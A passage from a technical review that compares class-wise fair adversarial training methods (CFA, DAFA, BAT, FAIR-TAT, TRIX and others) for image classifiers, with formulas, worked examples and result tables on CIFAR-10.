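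CFA also sets the strength of the robustness penalty separately for each class. It also averages the network's parameters over many checkpoints, leaving out those whose worst-class robust accuracy on held-out images is below a threshold. Medi and colleagues set the threshold at 20% and hold out 2% of each class, which is 100 images per class on CIFAR-10. If a class's true robust accuracy is 20%, an estimate from 100 images has a standard error of four percentage points, so whether a checkpoint near the threshold is included depends largely on chance.

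In Medi and colleagues' experiments, CFA raised a TRADES network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 18.7% to 21.3% on the worst class and from 49.8% to 50.3% on average. Averaging checkpoints alone changed neither figure. The gain must therefore come from the radii, the penalty strengths or the selection of checkpoints, but these results don't show which.

### A penalty on the spread

Lee and colleagues credit Ma, Wang and Liu with showing in 2022 that robustness conflicts with equality between classes, and that the conflict worsens as the training radius grows. Measurements at test time suggest the same. When *TRIX* attacked a TRADES network at radii up to 16/255, accuracy fell gradually on cars and trucks but collapsed on cats, birds and deer.

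Ma, Wang and Liu respond by penalising the variance of the robust risk across classes. The simplest penalty of this kind has the objective $\bar R+\lambda V$, where $\bar R$ is the mean of the class risks and $V$ their variance. Differentiating it with respect to the risk of class $k$ gives that class an effective weight of

$$w_k=\frac1K\big(1+2\lambda\,(R_k-\bar R)\big)$$

Penalising the variance of the class risks is also a form of reweighting. With three classes at risks of 2.0, 1.4 and 0.8 and $\lambda=0.5$, the weights are 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. If the risks were ten times closer together, the weights would be 0.35, 0.33 and 0.31, and they return to $1/K$ as the risks converge. CODAT penalises the standard deviation instead, so its weights depend only on the relative spacing of the risks and would be the same in both examples.

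### Taking weight from the classes that look alike

Most reweighting schemes are based on how badly the network does on a class and ignore what it mistakes that class for. Lee and colleagues observed that networks usually mistake an attacked cat for a dog or another animal, and rarely for a truck. They trained one robust network on cats and four other animal classes, and another on cats and four non-animal classes. The cat images were the same, but cats were the weakest class in the first network and the strongest in the second.

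They then tested what makes a class weak. In ten-class TRADES networks, a class's robust accuracy rose with its average distance from the other classes, measured inside the network, but showed no relation to the class's variance. This goes against the Gaussian model of Xu and colleagues, in which the harder class has the larger variance. However, ten classes from one dataset are few points for a correlation.

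They also prove that, in such a model, the hard class's error and the gap between the two classes' errors both shrink as the classes move apart. In the one-input example, moving the easy class from −2 to −3 lowers the hard class's robust error from 21.5% to 12.1% and the gap from 13.7 points to 7.3. A developer can't move the classes but can choose which boundary to shift.

Suppose that cats are centred on 0, dogs on 2 and trucks on −4, all with a standard deviation of 1, and that each boundary starts halfway between its two classes. If the classifier shifts the boundary with dogs to classify two more cats in every hundred correctly, it misclassifies about 2.2 more dogs in a hundred. Getting the same two cats by shifting the boundary with trucks misclassifies 8.8 more trucks in a hundred, because few cats lie beyond that boundary. Methods that take weight from the strongest classes, such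 as trucks here, therefore lose more accuracy on those classes for the same gain on cats.

DAFA (distance-aware fair adversarial training) therefore moves weight between pairs of classes, and moves more of it when the two are similar. Let $p_i(j)$ be the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ on attacked training images of class $i$. Every class starts with a weight of 1. For each pair, the class with the lower $p_i(i)$ counts as the harder one and receives

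$$\lambda\,p_i(j)\,p_j(j)$$

from the other, where $i$ is the harder class and $j$ the easier. The factor $p_i(j)$ measures how much the harder class resembles the easier one, and $p_j(j)$ takes more from classes that can afford it. Suppose the averages for three of the classes are these invented ones:

| True class | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" | Probability of "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
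| Cat | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Truck | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.70 |

The cat is harder than the dog, because 0.35 is less than 0.50. With $\lambda=1$, the cat receives 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125 from the dog. It receives only 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.021 from the truck, although the truck is the stronger class. The dog receives 0.014 from the truck. The final weights are 1.146 for the cat, 0.889 for the dog and 0.965 for the truck, which still sum to 3.

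DAFA multiplies both a class's cross-entropy on clean images and its training radius by the class weight, so the cat class would train at a radius of 9.2/255 and the dog class at 7.1/255. It leaves the robustness penalty of TRADES unweighted, because experiments in both the CFA and DAFA papers showed that a larger penalty on the worst class lowers clean accuracy without making that class more robust.

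The network trains for 70 epochs with equal weights. DAFA then computes the class weights once, from outputs that training has already produced, and keeps them to the end. This adds almost no computation, but mistakes in the weights can't be corrected later, and the direction of each transfer depends only on which of the two classes counts as harder. If the dog's 0.50 were 0.36, the cat would still gain 0.09 from the dog. At 0.34, the dog would count as the harder class and gain 0.07 from the cat. The most similar classes exchange the most weight, and their order of difficulty is also the most likely to differ between training and test images.

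Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with TRADES and measured an average robust accuracy of 49.8% and a worst-class accuracy of 21.3%. They used adaptive auto attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack that gives up on images that seem too hard to break. They averaged the results over the last five epochs of three runs, which avoids picking a lucky checkpoint.

| Version | Average | Worst class |
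|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| DAFA, radii only | 49.5 | 23.6 |
| DAFA, loss weights only | 49.4 | 28.1 |
| DAFA, both | 49.1 | 30.5 |

The loss weights account for 6.8 points of DAFA's 9.2-point gain and the radii for 2.3, so DAFA is mainly a reweighting method with a better rule for which classes to take weight from. Worst-class accuracy on clean images rose by only 2.2 points. If the same class is weakest with and without an attack, most of DAFA's gain comes from a lower boundary error, which FRL's weights hardly changed.

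The gains were smaller on the other datasets. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, a gain of one image in a hundred. On STL-10, a smaller dataset with ten classes, it rose from 7.7% to 10.7%, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

### Changing where the attack stops

After criticising reweighting, Sun and colleagues propose balance adversarial training (BAT), which needs no class statistics. It targets the two imbalances they blame, which are that PGD breaks some classes more easily than others and that some wrong classes attract more of the errors. The classes that attracted the most errors tended to be the weak ones.

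To even out the difficulty, BAT stops the attack on each image when the label changes. It keeps two versions, the last one that the network still classified correctly, $x_{\text{last}}$, and the first one that it got wrong, $x_{\text{first}}$. The loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x_{\text{last}}),y\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x),f(x_{\text{first}})\big)+\alpha\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal U,f(x_{\text{last}})\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal U,f(x_{\text{first}})\big)\Big]$$

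The last two terms pull the network's output towards the uniform distribution $\mathcal U$, so that no wrong class is favoured over the others. But they act on every prediction, so they also lower the probability of the correct class. A network could spread its errors evenly over the classes and still give a high-confidence prediction for each image.

Early stopping changes how BAT trains on weak classes. If the network misclassifies an image before the attack begins, the algorithm stops at once and both stored versions are the clean image, so BAT trains on it almost as ordinary training does. With the PGD-trained network of Xu and colleagues, this would have applied to about a third of the cat images.

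That may be why BAT does so well on clean images and so poorly under strong attacks. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, BAT had the highest clean accuracy, 87.2% on average and 74.0% in the worst class, against 82.0% and 65.7% for TRADES. Its worst-class robust accuracy was 17.8%, lower than the 21.3% of TRADES, although BAT had beaten TRADES in the worst class under 20-step PGD. One possible reason for the reversal is that pulling outputs towards uniform makes the network less confident, which can make the gradients less useful to PGD, but nobody has tested this for BAT.

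### Choosing the attack's target

An untargeted attack raises the loss by whatever route is easiest, usually towards the most similar class. A targeted attack lowers the loss of one chosen wrong class. Medi and colleagues train only on targeted attacks and choose the targets by how often the network wrongly predicts each class. Their class false positive score is

$$\mathrm{FPS}(c)=\frac{\text{number of images wrongly labelled } c}{\text{number of misclassified images}}$$

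For each training image, the method draws a target class with probability proportional to this score, leaving out the image's true class. If 25% of all errors are misclassifications as "cat" and 10% as "truck", the attack pushes a truck image towards "cat" with probability 0.25/0.90, or 28%. The paper's formula for the attack step has a plus sign, which would move the image away from the target, but its algorithm correctly minimises the target's loss. Medi and colleagues define the score on validation images, but the algorithm updates it during training. The algorithm also updates each class's training accuracy, which it uses to set the radius by CFA's rule.

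When they computed the score for publicly available robust networks, "cat" attracted the most errors, as expected. "Airplane" also attracted many, even though it is a fairly robust class. Robust accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

It isn't obvious why attacks that target the cat class should help it. Pushing a dog towards "cat" while keeping the label "dog" trains the network to classify fewer images as cats, which by itself protects dogs. Medi and colleagues explain the benefit using three classes, two of them close together. Untargeted attacks always push the two close classes towards each other, so the distant class keeps its whole region, whereas some targeted attacks push towards the distant class and move its boundary too. A simpler explanation is that targeted attacks are weaker. A cat pushed towards "airplane" is easier to learn than one pushed towards "dog", so the network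 loses less accuracy on cats.

Replacing PGD training with targeted training raised the worst-class accuracy of a PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 from 67.3% to 73.7% on clean images and from 15.4% to 18.7% under AutoAttack. Average accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.7% to 45.0%. Starting from TRADES instead of PGD training gave a worst-class gain of 2.1 points under AutoAttack. Combining targeted training with all of CFA gave a worst-class accuracy of 24.0% under AutoAttack, 2.7 points more than CFA alone.

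For CIFAR-100, the reported average of the weakest 10% of classes rose from 1.7% to 4.8% with TRADES as the base. These results need some caution, because TRADES with averaged parameters scores 14.9% on average in the same comparison, against 25.9% for plain TRADES.

Medi and colleagues also tested the networks on 18 kinds of ordinary image corruption. Compared with PGD training, FAIR-TAT's worst-class result was better on eight, worse on three and identical to two decimals on the other seven. Seven exact matches are unlikely for two separately trained networks, so some of those figures may be copying errors.

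### Strong attacks for weak classes only

In *TRIX*, the same three researchers then compared TRADES with a version that uses only targeted attacks, with the target drawn at random. The targeted version did as well or slightly better on cars, airplanes and trucks, but worse on cats and dogs. They concluded that weak attacks are enough for strong classes but weak classes need strong attacks, so TRIX mixes both kinds of attack.

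After a warm-up of 70 epochs, training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a weight for each class with DAFA's formula, but from the network's outputs on clean images.
2. For an image whose class has a weight no higher than the average, attack towards a wrong class drawn uniformly at random.
3. For all other images, run an untargeted attack.
4. Multiply the radius and the clean cross-entropy by the class weight, as DAFA does.

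The learning rate first falls at epoch 100 of 110, so TRIX measures the classes before the point when adversarially trained networks usually begin to memorise their hard images. It can still put a class in the wrong group, weak or strong, because DAFA's weights don't simply rank classes by difficulty. In the three-class example, the dog is much less robust than the truck but has the lowest weight, because DAFA moved so much of its weight to the cat. TRIX would treat the dog as a strong class and attack it weakly. On the full ten-class dataset, the dog also receives weight from other animals, so this may not happen.

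The researchers tested the parts of TRIX on CIFAR-10 under PGD at 8/255:

| Loss weights and radii | Untargeted attacks only, average / worst | Mixed attacks, average / worst |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 54.5 / 26.8 | 53.9 / 28.2 |
| Radii only | 54.6 / 31.2 | 53.5 / 30.7 |
| Both | 54.2 / 36.5 | 53.2 / 38.9 |

The top left cell is plain TRADES and the bottom left cell is DAFA. Mixing the attacks changed the worst class by +1.4, −0.5 and +2.4 points in the three rows and lowered the average in all of them. Adding DAFA's loss weights to the radii raised the worst class by 5.3 points with untargeted attacks and 8.2 with mixed ones. Most of TRIX's lead over TRADES therefore comes from the weights and radii it takes from DAFA.

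Under adaptive auto attack, over five runs, TRIX reached 32.7% accuracy on the worst class, compared with 30.2% for DAFA and 23.1% for TRADES. Its average accuracy was 49.1%, about the same as DAFA's 49.5%. The worst-class results of TRIX and DAFA each vary by about one point, so TRIX's 2.5-point lead is probably real but not large. On CIFAR-100, worst-class accuracy was 2.9% with TRIX and 2.4% with DAFA, a difference of less than one image.

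### Labels and training images

In adversarial distillation, a robust network (the teacher) supplies the training labels for another network (the student). The labels are the teacher's output probabilities, the kind of softened labels that reduce robust overfitting. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* makes these labels sharper for the classes on which the student has more trouble and softer for the others. It does this with a temperature $T$ for each class, which turns a teacher probability $p_j$ into

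$$\frac{p_j^{1/T}}{\sum_m p_m^{1/T}}$$

If the teacher gives a cat image 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer", a temperature of 0.5 produces the label 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 produces 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the "cat" logit is the student's probability minus the label. If the student currently gives "cat" 0.5, the gradient is −0.28 with the sharp label and 0.03 with the soft label, so training raises the logit in the first case and lowers it slightly in the second.

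A class weight can make such a push larger or smaller but can't reverse it. Otherwise, the temperatures serve the same purpose as weights, and setting them also requires an estimate of each class's error. Fair-ARD, a distillation method from 2023, is closer to class weighting. *TRIX* lists it among the methods that reweight classes by their vulnerability.

FairAT (2025) augments the hard training examples, so the network also sees altered copies of those images. More varied cat images might add new information about cats, which changing a weight or a radius cannot do. But augmentation starts from the same 5,000 cat images, so it probably adds less than generated images would.

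### The reported gains side by side

Three of the papers tested several of these methods with the published code, all on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. The table shows the change relative to TRADES in percentage points, first for the worst class and then for the average. It also includes WAT, which changes only the class weight.

| Method | What it changes | Source of class statistics | In Lee and colleagues | In *TRIX* | In Medi and colleagues |
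|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAT | Loss weights | Validation images | +7.2 / −3.5 | +5.7 / −3.6 | +5.6 / −3.9 |
| FRL | Loss weights and radii | Validation images | +4.5 / −5.1 | +3.6 / −4.4 | +4.5 / −5.8 |
| CFA | Radii, penalty strength, parameter averaging | Training and validation images | +6.3 / +1.0 | +3.8 / +1.1 | +2.6 / +0.5 |
| BAT | Stopping point of the attack, pull towards uniform outputs | None | −3.5 / −3.9 | −4.6 / −3.7 | 0.0 / −5.7 |
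| DAFA | Loss weights and radii, by similarity | Attacked training images | +9.2 / −0.8 | +7.1 / −0.3 | not tested |
| FAIR-TAT | Target of the attack, radii | Running training statistics | not tested | +5.0 / +0.6 | +2.1 / −1.2 |
| TRIX | Type of attack, with DAFA's weights and radii | Outputs on clean images | not tested | +9.5 / −0.7 | not tested |

The columns are not directly comparable. Lee and colleagues and *TRIX* used adaptive auto attack on a ResNet-18 and averaged the last five epochs of several runs. Medi and colleagues used standard AutoAttack on a PreAct-ResNet18 and reported the last checkpoint. Plain TRADES scored 21.3%, 23.1% and 18.7% on its worst class in the three papers. That range of more than four points is larger than the differences between most methods within a column.

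Two papers by the same researchers report results for FAIR-TAT that differ by almost three points. The later paper, *TRIX*, reports 5.0 points, which is close to the 5.3 they had reported for FAIR-TAT combined with CFA, so *TRIX* may have tested the combination.

Lee and colleagues and *TRIX* rank the five methods they both tested in the same order for the worst class, with DAFA first, then WAT, CFA, FRL and BAT. CFA is the only method that raises the average in all three columns, but its worst-class gain is one to three points smaller than WAT's in each.
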